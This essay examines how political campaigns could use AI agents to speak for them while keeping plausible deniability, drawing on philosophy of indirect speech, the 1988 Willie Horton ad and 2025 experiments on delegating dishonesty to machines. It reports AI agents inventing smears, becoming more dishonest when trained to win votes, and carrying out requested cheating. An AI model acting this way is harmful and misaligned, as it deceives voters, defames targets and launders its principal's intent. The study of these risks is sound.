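# Delegating speech to AI agents for plausible deniability

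## Speaking through an AI agent, and what it takes to deny it

A person has plausible deniability when they can disown a message or an act and nobody can hold them to it, even if nobody believes the denial. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp, in *Just saying, just kidding*, traces the phrase to a 1948 US National Security Council paper, which defined covert operations as ones planned so that the government "can plausibly disclaim any responsibility for them". People usually get this deniability by using a go-between, such as an aide, a contractor or a friend who passes on a rumour. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as posting and replying without a person approving each step, can now serve as the go-between. In intent laundering, a person gets something said through a go-between they have shaped, so that their own intent no longer shows.

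American political campaigns already use such agents to converse with voters. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), campaigns give the agents approved material and instructions on how to engage voters, and the agents can hold thousands of conversations a day. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), Nathan Rifkin, who helps run a texting firm for progressive groups, warned that people can lead a chatbot to say "some pretty horrific things" in the candidate's voice.

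Suppose a campaign gives an AI agent a social media account and tells it to win arguments under a rival's posts. Over a weekend the agent writes several hundred replies, some of which falsely claim that the rival's charity pocketed donations. When reporters ask about the claim, the campaign says nobody told the agent to make it.

The campaign is the principal, the person or organisation the agent speaks for. It is also the operator because its own staff set up and run the agent, though it could have hired a consultancy to do that. The developer is the company that trained the underlying language model, and it probably doesn't know about the rival. The staff wrote a system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before any user's message. Writing that prompt is one form of steering, which covers anything that shapes what an AI system tends to say, such as training, instructions,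 a described personality or a goal.

The campaign may be telling the truth. It may also have wanted the smear and counted on getting it.

### Four ways to instruct the agent

The most direct way to get the smear is for a staff member to type the sentence about the charity and have the agent post it. Less directly, the campaign can write explicit rules, for instance that whenever someone praises the charity, the agent should cast doubt on its accounts. The campaign can be vaguer still and give the agent a personality or a goal, such as "you are a fierce partisan; win the arguments". Or it can write a bland prompt and rely on having picked an agent already known for smearing people.

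An agent given only a goal can produce falsehoods that nobody asked for. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models write campaign statements from real candidates' biographies. Simulated voters, played by another language model, chose between pairs of statements, and the researchers trained the models on the winners. With a training method that also used the voters' comments, the share of statements containing disinformation rose from 5.7 to 7.2 per cent in one model and from 5.1 to 6.4 per cent in the other, although both had instructions to stay truthful. The rise is modest, and the study trained its models to win, whereas a campaign would more often just tell an agent to. The starting rates matter more for the campaign's defence. If an agent's replies contained disinformation at those rates, about twenty-five of every five hundred would contain it before anyone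 trained the agent to win. That makes it believable that any one of them was an accident, but it also makes such accidents foreseeable, which weakens the campaign's defence.

The likelihood ratio is the standard measure of how much the instruction reveals. It is how many times likelier the instruction is if the campaign wanted the smear than if it did not. Multiplying the initial odds that the campaign wanted the smear by this ratio gives the updated odds. All the numbers in this table are invented, including the starting odds of 1 to 4, which correspond to one campaign in five wanting a smear.

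| What the record shows | Campaigns leaving it, per 1,000 that want a smear | Campaigns leaving it, per 1,000 that do not | Likelihood ratio | Probability of design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The smear, word for word | 100 | 1 | 100 | 96% |
| A rule to cast doubt on the charity | 200 | 10 | 20 | 83% |
| A goal: win the arguments | 400 | 200 | 2 | 33% |
| A bland prompt, and an agent known for smears | 300 | 240 | 1.25 | 24% |

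In the last row, the investigator's estimate rises only from 20 to 24 per cent, which hardly justifies a subpoena. The increase is small because I have assumed that careful campaigns also pick this agent, perhaps because it is cheap or quick. If the agent stood out only for being nasty, few careful campaigns would pick it, and choosing it would be almost as strong evidence against a campaign as a written rule.

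A human aide may have learned what the boss wants over years of working together, so what the aide does is some evidence of the boss's wishes. An AI agent has only its model, its prompt and the conversation. Given the same three, it is just as likely to smear a rival for a campaign that would be appalled as for one that hoped for it. The evidence of the campaign's intent is therefore in what it chose and what it did once it knew about the smear, not in the smear itself.

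That second kind of evidence can be strong. Suppose the logs show that staff ran a trial, read a smear in the output and left the prompt alone. Suppose also, again with invented numbers, that 60 per cent of campaigns that wanted the smear would do this, compared with 6 per cent of those that didn't. This evidence is then ten times as likely if the campaign wanted the smear. For the campaign that only said "win the arguments", it raises the probability that it intended the smear from 33 to 83 per cent. Earlier drafts of the prompt and the time between the first complaint and the deletion would help in the same way.

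Even a high probability of guilt may not justify blame. Peet (2024), in *The Puzzle of Plausible Deniability*, borrows a case from legal philosophy in which a thousand people attend a rodeo, only ten of them paid, and all we know about Mickaël is that he was there. There is a 99 per cent chance that he sneaked in, yet most people think it would be wrong to convict him on that basis. Peet explains this by proposing that holding someone responsible requires knowledge, and we cannot rule out that Mickaël was one of the ten who paid. He makes his account conditional on the premise about knowledge, which one could reject. If he is right, knowing that most campaigns that use this agent want smears is not enough to blame a particular campaign, however high the percentage. A dictated sentence or an annotated trial run does not have this limitation, because it is evidence about that campaign in particular.

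### What the principal denies, and to whom

The campaign can make three kinds of denial. In a denial of meaning, it admits the words but disputes what they meant, for example by saying that the reply about the charity was only a question. In a denial of authorship, it admits that the words appeared but says that the agent came up with them. In a denial of authenticity, it says that the words never appeared, for example by claiming that the screenshot is a forgery.

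People who speak through human go-betweens make the same denials. In February 2026, a video on President Trump's social media account ended with a clip showing Barack and Michelle Obama's faces on apes. The White House first called it an "internet meme video" (Ceballos, 2026, *Trump shares, then deletes, racist image of the Obamas*) and dismissed the objections as "fake outrage", which amounts to a denial of meaning. Hours later, it deleted the post and denied authorship, saying that a staffer had put it up in error (Fortune, 2026). Trump then told reporters "I didn't make a mistake" (WYSU, 2026, *Trump refuses to apologize after posting racist meme of the Obamas*).

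The two defences are hard to reconcile, because the first treats the post as the president's own and defends it. Still, the order of events does not establish who posted the clip or why, since a press office can defend a post before asking where it came from. ABC News' *Trump hasn't disciplined or fired staffer he says posted video* (2026) reported that Trump had not punished the staffer he said had posted the clip, which also fits both a forgiven mistake and a post that no one senior had minded. A record of who was logged in and what they had been told would be more informative. With an AI agent there is no one to discipline, but the campaign can rewrite the prompt or switch the agent off, and whether it does so is the same kind of evidence as whether a staffer is disciplined.

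An AI agent also creates a second message, since the campaign gives the agent an instruction and the agent then publishes a post. To disown the post, the campaign has to explain what it meant by the instruction, arguing that "win" did not mean "lie". Henry II was in a similar position in 1170. According to Camp, he reputedly asked whether no one would rid him of a troublesome priest, and after his knights killed Thomas Becket, he denied that he had meant for them to do it.

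According to Camp, this kind of denial works only as long as the words have at least one reasonable reading in context that leaves out the message the speaker disowns. The instruction "Win the arguments" easily meets this condition, but "Make sure nobody trusts that charity again" probably does not.

What a denial has to achieve depends on who is listening. In matters of conscience, the listener is the principal, who wants to keep thinking well of themselves. A vague instruction helps because the principal never has to put the bad act into words. In experiments published in 2025, people who could give a machine a loose goal cheated more on die rolls than people who had to spell out the cheating. In public opinion, a campaign needs only enough doubt for supporters to stay and for reporters to write "the campaign says", so it can do well with a story that most people disbelieve.

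In court, the strength of the denial depends on the fault that the law requires for liability, meaning a state of mind or carelessness. If the law requires intent, a plaintiff must show, roughly, that the campaign wanted the smear or knew it would happen, and "the machine did it" is a good answer. It is a weaker answer to recklessness, which requires only that the campaign knew of a serious risk and went ahead, because a campaign that knew how often such models make things up knew the risk. It is a poor answer to negligence, which requires only that a careful campaign would have seen the risk and guarded against it. It is no defense under strict liability, which doesn't require fault.

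A court does not have to accept the principal's account of what they meant. Camp argues that legal liability for indirect speech depends on how a reasonable speaker would expect a reasonable hearer to take the words. When the hearer is a language model, the nearest equivalent would be what a reasonable operator would expect that model to do with that prompt. An operator can easily find this out by running the prompt a few hundred times before the agent goes live.

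### Deniability as a bet

*The logic of indirect speech* (Pinker, Nowak and Lee, 2008) models why people hint when a plain statement would be clearer. In its example, a police officer stops a driver for running a red light, and the driver doesn't know whether this officer takes bribes or arrests people who offer them. He can say nothing, offer $50 outright, or remark that perhaps they could take care of it here. A corrupt officer understands the remark and takes the money. An honest officer understands it too, but writes a ticket instead of arresting the driver because he could not prove bribery in court.

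The $50 is theirs, but the other figures below are invented: a ticket costs $200, an arrest is as bad as losing $5,000, and 30 per cent of officers are honest.

| The driver | Corrupt officer | Honest officer | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Offers the bribe openly | $50 | $5,000 | $1,535 |
| Hints | $50 | $200 | $95 |

Let q be the share of honest officers, and let c₀, c₁ and c₂ be the costs to the driver of a bribe, a ticket and an arrest. The expected cost is c₁ for silence, qc₂ + (1 − q)c₀ for an open offer, and qc₁ + (1 − q)c₀ for a hint. Because c₀ < c₁ < c₂, the hint has the lowest expected cost whenever the driver might meet either kind of officer.

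The case for hinting depends on the two kinds of officer having different thresholds for acting. A corrupt officer acts on a fairly vague remark, but an honest one needs a more direct remark, because innocent drivers also say vague things and a failed arrest would hurt the officer. The driver therefore chooses a remark between the two thresholds. Pinker and colleagues show that if both kinds instead grew likelier to act at the same steady rate as the driver's words became more direct, hinting would never be best. The driver should then keep quiet when the share of honest officers exceeds (c₁ − c₀)/(c₂ − c₀), about 3 per cent with these numbers, and be blunt when it is smaller.

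When a campaign speaks through a machine, the explicitness of the instruction takes the place of the directness of the remark. The lower threshold is the point at which the agent starts to smear, and the upper one is the point at which a court or an election regulator could prove that the campaign wanted it. The parallel is imperfect, because the driver speaks to the same person who might arrest him, while the agent merely complies and the danger comes from whoever reads the record later. But the model carries over well enough to give testable predictions. If it holds, campaigns with something to hide will write the vaguest prompt that still works, and will write vaguer ones as penalties rise. An agent that smears when told only to "win" lowers the first threshold and widens the gap between the two. Developers could raise that threshold by training models not to smear unless the prompt is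 explicit, and lawmakers could lower the upper one with better records or a lower standard of fault.

The bet does not explain why people hint even when their meaning is almost certain. Peet reports that in *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, Lee and Pinker showed people a dialogue much like the driver's, and most put the probability of an intended bribe at 99 per cent. Pinker and colleagues had already proposed that a plain statement creates common knowledge, in which each party knows, knows that the other knows, and so on without end. A hint leaves a break somewhere in that chain, which can be enough to keep up a relationship. They write that this sort of deniability need not be plausible, "only possible".

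### Deniability as a social rule

In *Non-Epistemic Deniability*, the philosopher Sam Berstler accepts that doubt sometimes protects a speaker. But she argues that a denial can also succeed when everyone knows what the speaker intended and knows that the others know, because social norms can forbid people to act on what they know.

MIT's *Why bother with plausible deniability?*, an article on Berstler's work, gives an office example. Brad has leaked company information. At a meeting, Linda looks straight at him and says she is sure that no one there would ever dream of leaking. Everyone understands the accusation, but Brad cannot demand an apology for it. Berstler calls this practice two-tracking. The group keeps an official channel, where people stay courteous, and an unofficial one, where they may jab at each other within limits. Members may not bring up in the official channel what happened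 in the unofficial one. Hints belong to the unofficial channel by default, so Linda's hint protects her in a way that a plain accusation would not.

An open secret can also protect a speaker from objections. In another of Berstler's examples, a whole office knows that Mark and Coraline are having an affair, and nobody may mention it. A colleague mutters that the place needs fewer extracurricular activities. Mark cannot object without showing that he understood the remark, and so admitting that there is something everyone knows.

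In her general account, a speaker has deniability for an act, under some norm, when that norm forbids others to respond in a particular way. Two conditions narrow this account. The speaker must want to avoid the response, and speaking indirectly must be a good way of avoiding it. The second condition excludes cases where the speaker's power alone prevents the response. If Brad says nothing because Linda controls his budget, he would have said nothing to a blunt accusation either, so hinting made no difference. By the same reasoning, a principal whom nobody dares to cross gains little by speaking through an AI agent.

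The norm can also be legal. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), which Berstler adapts, a lawyer asks a witness whether he has ever had a Swiss bank account, and the witness says that his company had one for about six months. He had also had a personal account. He meant to mislead, but perjury requires a false assertion and he had not made one, so he was not guilty of perjury, whatever prosecutors knew. A law that held a campaign responsible only for sentences its staff wrote would protect users of AI agents in the same way.

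Berstler writes about people talking to people, and her argument rests on hypotheses about how norms work, supported by examples but no measurements. Applied to the campaign, her argument implies that deniability depends on where the agent speaks. Under a rival's posts, there is little courtesy to preserve, and the rival can say "your bot is lying about my charity" without breaking any rule. On her account, the agent therefore adds little protection there, and the campaign must hope for real doubt about its intent. Inside a party, the agent could protect headquarters without fooling anyone, if every local official knows that it does the dirty work but none may bring it up at a meeting.

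Publishing the system prompt would help show which account is right. Suppose it contained the rule about the charity. If the bet under uncertainty is the right account, the denial should fail, because the rule is the missing proof. If a norm sustained the denial, the officials who knew all along would learn nothing new, and they would keep saying that the bot had malfunctioned until one of them was willing to break the norm in public.

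## Coded appeals and the Willie Horton advertisement

In the 1988 US presidential election, supporters of the Republican George H. W. Bush ran an advertisement that used both a coded appeal and a speaker outside the campaign. A coded appeal seems innocent but has a second meaning that part of the audience picks up. The advertisement was openly about crime, and a few years later journalists came to read its second meaning as race.

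In the thirty-second ad, transcribed in the Carl Albert Center's *Bush and Dukakis on Crime-2 (Willie Horton)* (1988), the narrator says that Bush supports the death penalty for first-degree murderers, while his Democratic opponent, Governor Michael Dukakis of Massachusetts, opposes it and "allowed first-degree murderers to have weekend passes from prison". One of them was Willie Horton, who was serving a life sentence for murdering a boy in a robbery. He fled while on a pass, kidnapped a couple, stabbed the man and repeatedly raped the woman. The script never mentions race, but the ad shows a mug shot of Horton, who is Black.

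Larry McCarthy, a political consultant, made the ad for Americans for Bush, an offshoot of the National Security Political Action Committee (NSPAC), which paid for it. According to *Attack Dog* (Mayer, 2012), McCarthy worried that television stations might find the mug shot inflammatory. He gave them a version without it and, once they approved it, sent the version with the photograph, claiming that he was fixing an error. The swap is good evidence that McCarthy knew the picture would affect viewers in a way the words did not, but weaker evidence that he was thinking of race. He told a reporter that his reaction to the mug shot had been "This is every suburban mother's greatest fear", which fits either a racial strategy or a search for the most frightening convict available.

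### Who denied what

The group that ran the ad denied that its message was about race. Floyd Brown, who had hired McCarthy, says in Retro Report's *Willie Horton Ads That Changed the Game* that people were rightly scared of a hardened criminal and that "it doesn't matter if he's black or white or yellow or purple". The Bush campaign denied making the ad and said it bore no responsibility for it.

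The campaign was willing to use the subject itself, though. Bush had been telling Horton's story since June, and his campaign manager, Lee Atwater, said voters would wonder whether Horton was Dukakis's running mate, as Blakemore recounts for History.com. The campaign soon ran its own ad about the prison passes, without Horton's picture. Susan Estrich, who managed the Dukakis campaign, told Retro Report that the race had shown the value of finding an outside group to run the kind of ad "that the candidate himself can't do".

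Whether the campaign's denial was true mattered legally because Bush had accepted public funding, which barred him from taking contributions. The ad was a lawful independent expenditure unless his campaign had coordinated it with NSPAC, in which case it was an illegal in-kind contribution. In May 1990, the Ohio Democratic Party and Black Elected Democrats of Ohio took the matter to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law.

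The investigators found contacts between the two sides but no instruction. Bush's media consultant, Roger Ailes, had employed McCarthy for six years, until late 1987, and the two men spoke at least twice during the campaign. The FEC's account of the case mentions a telephone call in June 1988 and a media technician who worked for both organisations. In 1991 the commission found "reason to believe" that both had broken the law. Its general counsel, Lawrence Noble, told Mayer that the testimony contained many discrepancies and that he had wanted to investigate further, but the three Republican and three Democratic commissioners deadlocked along party lines. The commission closed the file on 3 December 1991, according to the FEC's *MUR #3069* (1991). It attributed the outcome to inconclusive evidence.

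The complainants sued, and in April 1995 a federal district court upheld the dismissal. The judge asked only whether the commission's conclusions were reasonable, including its view that the technician had no say in strategy. No court decided whether the campaign had coordinated the ad.

Roger Stone, a Republican operative, said in a 2008 documentary that Atwater had locked his office door, played him the Horton spot and told him that "a couple boys" would put up the money for it independently. If that is true, Bush's campaign manager knew about the arrangement. But the evidence is weak, because Stone was describing, twenty years later, a private conversation with a man who had died in 1991. Ailes and McCarthy have always denied discussing ideas illegally, and Mayer reports no evidence to the contrary.

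McCarthy had worked for Ailes for six years and could guess what sort of ad Ailes would welcome, so he hardly needed instructions. Coordination rules are hard to apply to two people who already understand each other. A campaign has no such history with an AI agent, so it usually has to tell the agent what it wants, which leaves a record if someone is required to keep one.

A principal can also make a disavowal more credible by sacrificing something for it. According to the FEC's *MUR #3556* (1992), when Brown set out to support Bush again in 1992, the president himself joined a complaint against him. The complaint stated that the efforts of Brown and his associates were causing "severe harm" to the re-election campaign, and that the campaign had tried everything short of litigation before the commission to stop them. This reveals little about 1988, because by 1992 the Horton ad had a bad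 reputation and Bush had new reasons to keep its sponsors away. But it offers a standard for judging how hard a campaign tried to stop an AI agent that it disowns.

### Why naming a coded message may weaken it

Open racism was once ordinary in American campaigns. *Trumping the Equality Norm* (Anspach, 2021) reports that segregationist politicians publicly called Black Americans savages as late as 1948, and that polls in that decade found almost half of white people thought Black people were less intelligent. Court rulings, the desegregation of the army and the civil rights movement then helped establish a norm of racial equality.

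The political scientist Tali Mendelberg built her theory of coded appeals on that norm. In *The Race Card* (2001), she argues that politicians want the votes of white people who resent Black people's claims on public resources, but don't want to look racist. Many white voters hold negative stereotypes but sincerely believe in equality and don't want to think of themselves as racist. An implicit appeal suits both groups. The politician takes a conservative position on an issue such as crime or welfare and alludes to race only in passing, most easily with a picture. Voters can respond to the allusion without realizing it.

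By her definition, an explicit appeal uses racial nouns or adjectives to express hostility, stereotype Black people or present them as a threat. She expects it to fail because voters notice that it breaks the norm and check their own reaction. It follows that an opponent can make an implicit appeal ineffective by saying openly that it is about race.

The effect she measures is racial priming, in which people's existing racial attitudes come to have more influence on their political choices. Voters can be primed without becoming more prejudiced. In an experiment by Valentino, Hutchings and White during the 2000 campaign, racial resentment had no significant effect on candidate choice among people who saw no ad. Racial resentment had a 62-point effect among those who saw a Bush ad about wasteful spending that showed pictures of Black people beside the negative statements.

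Mendelberg treats the 1988 campaign as an example of both parts of the theory. For nineteen of its twenty-two weeks, neither the candidates nor the press treated the Horton story as racial. Then, on 21 October, the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson accused the Bush campaign of playing on white fears. Bush's side vehemently denied the charge and most commentators concluded that it was untrue, but Bush's ratings, which had been rising, began to fall.

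One campaign cannot establish the cause of that slide, because other events happened in the same weeks. On 13 October, Dukakis gave a flat answer when a debate question asked whether he would want the death penalty for someone who raped and murdered his wife. Estrich thinks that answer, more than the Horton ad, lost him the election, so it could account for some of the lead Bush had before the slide.

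If Mendelberg is right, though, deniability can protect the speaker without protecting the message. Most commentators accepted Bush's denial, but the message still lost force because voters needed only to notice its racial content, without proof that he intended it. In Berstler's terms, Jackson had moved an unofficial message into the official channel.

Mendelberg also classifies an appeal as racial by its content, regardless of its author's intent or its effect on voters. A candidate can therefore make a racial appeal unintentionally, although Mendelberg concludes that the Horton appeal was largely designed as one.

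### Do coded appeals work better than open ones?

Mendelberg tested the theory in three experiments, with 77, 251 and 228 white participants in Michigan and New Jersey. In the two larger ones, participants watched television news about a campaign, with images of welfare recipients. The versions differed in whether the recipients were Black or white and whether the report used racial words. Racial attitudes had the most influence when viewers saw Black recipients and heard no racial words. She also analysed a 1988 national survey of 900 white people, using interview dates to estimate which stage of the Horton story each person had been exposed to. The pattern was the same, though other things in the campaign were also changing over those dates.

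A much larger study did not find the difference. Huber and Lapinski (2006), in *The "Race Card" Revisited*, ran two randomised experiments with more than 6,300 respondents, who were assigned ads to watch at home. The implicit ad attacked welfare over a picture of a Black woman. The explicit ad added that too many recipients, "especially blacks", took advantage of taxpayers. Other respondents saw an ad on an unrelated subject or one showing a white woman. People tended to reject the explicit ad, but the implicit ad was no better than the explicit one at bringing racial resentment into their opinions. For less educated citizens, the researchers write in a passage reprinted by The Society Pages, explicit appeals "do not generate the egalitarian counter-reaction that inhibits racial priming".

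In 2008 Mendelberg replied in *Racial Priming Revived* that the larger study had failed to show many participants their ads. An earlier study by Clinton and Lapinski, which used the same home television system, had lost at least 62 per cent of its first wave to technical failures, and she assumed that roughly the same share had missed their ads here. If only 38 per cent of people saw their ad and the researchers counted everyone, a true effect of ten points would show up as about four. The 6,300 respondents would then provide about as much statistical power as 900 who had all seen the right ad. That is still more than the 556 people in her own three experiments, so missing ads alone cannot make the large study the weaker one.

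Mendelberg also objected to the order of the questions. Huber and Lapinski asked about racial attitudes just before showing the ads. If the questions brought race to mind, they primed every group, including the people who then saw a harmless ad, and a larger sample would not fix that. Huber and Lapinski had accepted this risk because the ads might have changed the answers if they had asked afterwards. Mendelberg's solution is to measure the attitudes well in advance.

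She also pointed to 17 experiments and surveys, with more than 5,000 participants, that found racial cues shaping opinion. As she describes them, most compare a racial cue with no racial cue or with a favourable one. They show that coded appeals can work, but few test whether coded appeals work better than open ones, which is what matters for deniability. Two experiments by White make that comparison. In the first, a newspaper article described a politician who opposed the Iraq war because it discriminated against African Americans, because it took money from programmes for the poor, or for a reason unconnected with race. Among white readers, only the version about the poor made feelings about Black people count for more in their opinions. The second experiment found the same pattern using "inner city" families and food stamps. The two experiments had only 101 and 181 white participants.

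Huber and Lapinski answered that the concerns about their experiments were unfounded and that the evidence against the theory was far stronger than the evidence for it. In a rejoinder, *Racial Priming Issues in Research Design and Interpretation*, Mendelberg listed what the two sides agreed on, including that implicit messages prime racial attitudes. That leaves explicit messages as the main point of dispute, which matters because a campaign gains from coding a message only if saying it openly would hurt the campaign.

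Explicit racial appeals may have become less damaging to politicians since then. In a 2018 paper, Valentino, Neuner and Vandenbroek found that voters no longer punished such appeals in the way Mendelberg's theory predicts. If so, a politician has less reason to use code or to pay someone else to speak. The White House deleted the video of the Obamas, which suggests that explicit appeals still do some political damage, but if most politicians took the norm against them seriously, it would have been difficult for Trump to refuse to apologise.

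### AI agents as carriers

The philosopher Jennifer Saul, who calls coded appeals dogwhistles, separates intentional ones from unintentional ones. An intentional dogwhistle comes from someone who designs a message to have a hidden meaning, and an unintentional one comes from someone who repeats the message without realising it has that meaning. The person repeating it may spread it much further than its author could. A television reporter who showed Horton's mug shot in an ordinary story about crime policy in 1988 would be an example.

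Saul's categories concern people, so applying them to AI agents is an inference. It seems fairly safe for the unwitting carrier, because that role requires no understanding of the hidden meaning. An agent that writes text may be able to make a coded appeal without a mug shot. In a telephone survey of 290 white Americans, Hurwitz and Peffley asked whether to spend money on prisons for violent criminals or on antipoverty programmes. Half the sample heard "violent inner-city criminals" instead, and racial attitudes influenced the answers only in that half. A language model's training data includes many articles about crime that use "inner city", so the model could easily produce the phrase without any prompting about race.

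If coded messages move voters more than others do, a campaign that keeps whichever messages work best will end up with coded ones without asking for them. El and Zou's models became somewhat more dishonest through a similar selection process, though the study did not measure racial code. The result would look the same whether the campaign had failed to notice the pattern or had noticed and welcomed it.

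To tell a deliberate coded appeal from an accidental one, investigators could look for the kind of switch McCarthy made in 1988, when he showed one version of the advertisement to the people who could stop him and another to the public. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a prompt that staff submitted for review and then changed before launch. A campaign would also have trouble calling the "inner-city" wording an accident if it sent that wording only to voters it had scored as racially resentful. Investigators could also rerun the agent with a white suspect or a rural town in place of the original details to see whether the loaded language disappeared. The results would be evidence of the campaign's intent only if its staff had seen similar results and carried on.

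AI agents may also make it harder for an opponent to expose a coded appeal. Jackson could point to one story that the whole country had heard. An agent that texts thousands of voters privately can word each message differently, and a voter who receives one odd phrase has little reason to suspect a pattern. If Mendelberg is right that coded appeals lose their power once someone points them out, sending them in scattered, private messages would preserve that power, even if the campaign never had to deny anything.

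### Is "the AI wrote it" a figleaf?

Saul uses the term "figleaf" for a remark that makes an accompanying offensive remark seem acceptable, or at least keeps the audience from concluding that the speaker is a bigot. A familiar example is "I'm not a racist, but." Like other denials aimed at public opinion, a figleaf only has to give supporters a reason to keep backing the speaker.

"The AI wrote it" could do part of this job, although this too is an inference from Saul's account. A speaker who says it after a scandal is mainly denying authorship, which protects the speaker but abandons the message. A notice given in advance works more like an ordinary figleaf. If an account's profile says "automated, may be edgy", followers can enjoy a racist joke and treat it as a glitch or a bit of fun, and the campaign does not have to take it down. xAI's explanations of political posts by its chatbot Grok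 are a real case to check for both uses.

Blaming an AI agent is in one respect a weaker excuse than "I'm not a racist", because it invites people to ask who set the agent up. It may therefore work best on people who think an AI agent has a mind of its own, and worst on those who know that whoever deploys an agent can instruct it through a system prompt.

Thompson and Busby have run experiments on whether justifying a coded message protects the speaker, and a similar experiment could test the excuse that an AI agent wrote it. All participants would read the same coded post from a campaign. One group would get no explanation, another would get an ordinary justification, and a third would be told that an AI agent had written the post. The researchers would then measure support for the candidate separately from racial priming. If the third group forgave the candidate while their racial attitudes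 still weighed more heavily on their opinions, the campaign would have benefited from the message without being blamed for it.

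## The 2025 cheating experiments on vague instructions to machines

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments that tested whether people ask for more dishonesty when they can keep the request vague. Participants could lie for money or have a machine lie for them, and the researchers varied how explicitly they had to ask. Although no participant posted anything in public, the experiments measured whether principals would ask for dishonesty and whether agents would carry it out, both of which intent laundering requires.

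The idea goes back to a 2007 experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang on what they called "moral wiggle room". Participants chose between taking $6 and leaving a stranger $1, or taking $5 and giving the stranger $5. Most took the equal split. In another version, participants knew their own payment but not the stranger's, which they could look up for free with one click. Many chose not to click and took the $6 without knowing whether it hurt the stranger. Köbis and colleagues expected people to find the same comfort in giving a machine vague instructions.

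### Rules, examples and a dial

In the first two studies, participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents. Reporting ten sixes earned 60 cents, so lying could add at most 25 cents. The task is artificial, but earlier research found that cheating in it predicts fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices.

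Study 1 randomly assigned 597 people in the United States to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways. Study 2 repeated this with 801 people, but let those in the machine groups choose to report the rolls themselves. The results of the two studies were nearly the same when Study 2's machine groups were limited to the people who chose to delegate.

| Who or what reported the rolls | What a participant had to do to cheat | Stayed honest |
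|---|---|---|
| The participant | Report a number that did not come up | 95% |
| A machine following rules | Write a false rule, such as "if the roll is 2, report 6" | 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Pick a set of examples with inflated reports | 50% |
| A machine given a goal | Turn a dial from "maximize accuracy" towards "maximize profit" | 15% |

When people delegated the task to a machine by writing explicit rules, honesty fell by about 20 percentage points, which the researchers had not expected. It fell by another 60 when people set a dial instead. Because Study 1 assigned people at random, at least 60 in every 100 must have been willing to set a dishonest dial but unwilling to write a dishonest rule. Having to write the lie as a rule would have kept these people honest, so they are not determined cheats.

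Some of that gap may come from how the researchers counted. The dial had seven positions, and they classed any setting other than "maximize accuracy" as cheating. People turning the dial at random would have been classed as honest 14 per cent of the time, which is about what the studies found. Someone who saw accuracy and profit as two ordinary business aims might have set the dial in the middle without meaning to lie.

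Confusion cannot explain the whole result, though. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, at least a third of the people who left "maximize accuracy" chose "maximize profit". If they had chosen among the other settings at random, only a sixth would have done so. The training examples are clearer evidence, because honesty still fell to 50 per cent even though a separate group of participants mostly predicted correctly what a machine trained on each set would do.

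A follow-up experiment by Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues, reported in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, tested more directly whether people knew what they were asking for. The researchers told some participants which setting would produce which behaviour. They also changed some of the labels, replacing "maximize profit" with "maximize cheating". The new label reduced cheating substantially, but the information did not, even though participants read and understood it.

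So people knowingly asked for cheating, as long as the setting was not labeled that way. This is closer to Berstler's account of deniability than to the driver's bet with the police officer, because the wording protected people even when there was no real doubt about what they wanted. The label may also have suggested what the experimenter thought of cheating, since an experimenter seems to allow it by calling the setting "profit" and to disapprove of it by calling the setting "cheating". Köbis and colleagues asked their participants about guilt and responsibility but found no clear pattern. The theory that vagueness eases the conscience therefore rests on participants' behavior, with little support from the feelings they reported.

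### Do people look for the vague option?

In Study 2, about half of the participants delegated the task, whether the machine took rules, examples or a goal. Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more people would delegate when the interface was vague. People did use the vagueness when they had it.

But each participant saw only one interface, so nobody could choose a dial over a set of rules. Study 2 therefore did not test the prediction, drawn from Pinker and colleagues' model, that campaigns with something to hide will seek out vagueness. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) takes up these findings and calls for more research on delegation. It says people prefer agents that cheat covertly when the agents' design implies it, which is more than the dial experiments can support.

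In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues let principals choose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier die rolls. Principals preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) describes a similar result from an older experiment with human agents by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber. Principals tended to choose the agents who would give the least to others, and donations fell.

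A campaign that picks a model known for smears makes a similar choice, but the choice reveals less about its intent. The campaign may have had other reasons to pick that model, while principals in the laboratory could judge agents only by their past reports.

### Written instructions

Campaigns mostly instruct agents in writing, as participants did in Study 3. Each of the 390 participants wrote one instruction for a human agent and one for a language model, and also reported the die rolls themselves. They then reread each instruction and said what they had meant the agent to report. By their own account, they meant about a quarter of the instructions as requests to cheat. The researchers found no clear difference between instructions for people and instructions for machines, but each participant wrote both and may have wanted to be consistent.

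The rate of cheating with a text box, a quarter, is about the same as among people who had to write explicit rules, and far below the 85 per cent who cheated with the dial. This complicates the finding about vagueness, because people can be as vague as they like in a blank text box. One possible explanation is that the dial gave people a ready-made euphemism, whereas those with a text box had to write their own. The text box result is therefore the better guide to what someone writing a system prompt would do. A product that offered campaigns a slider from "polite" to "effective" would be more like the dial.

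Some participants wrote blunt instructions. In a later study on taxes, one wrote "Taxes are theft. Report 0 income", according to Scientific American. Another participant told the agent to do what it thought was right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

Instructions like the second one are hard to classify. Human raters who read all the instructions judged that 40 per cent asked for cheating, while the writers themselves put the figure at 25 per cent. Most of the extra cases were requests for partial cheating, which raters saw in 25 per cent of the instructions and writers acknowledged in 10 per cent. The raters may have read too much into innocent phrases, or the writers may have played down what they had wanted, a bias the researchers consider possible. Critics face the same two explanations when a campaign denies that it meant what they took it to mean.

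The researchers also used GPT-4 as a rater. It labelled 26 per cent of the instructions as cheating, almost the same share as the writers admitted to. If the human raters were right, an automated audit of campaigns' prompts could miss many hints that a person would notice.

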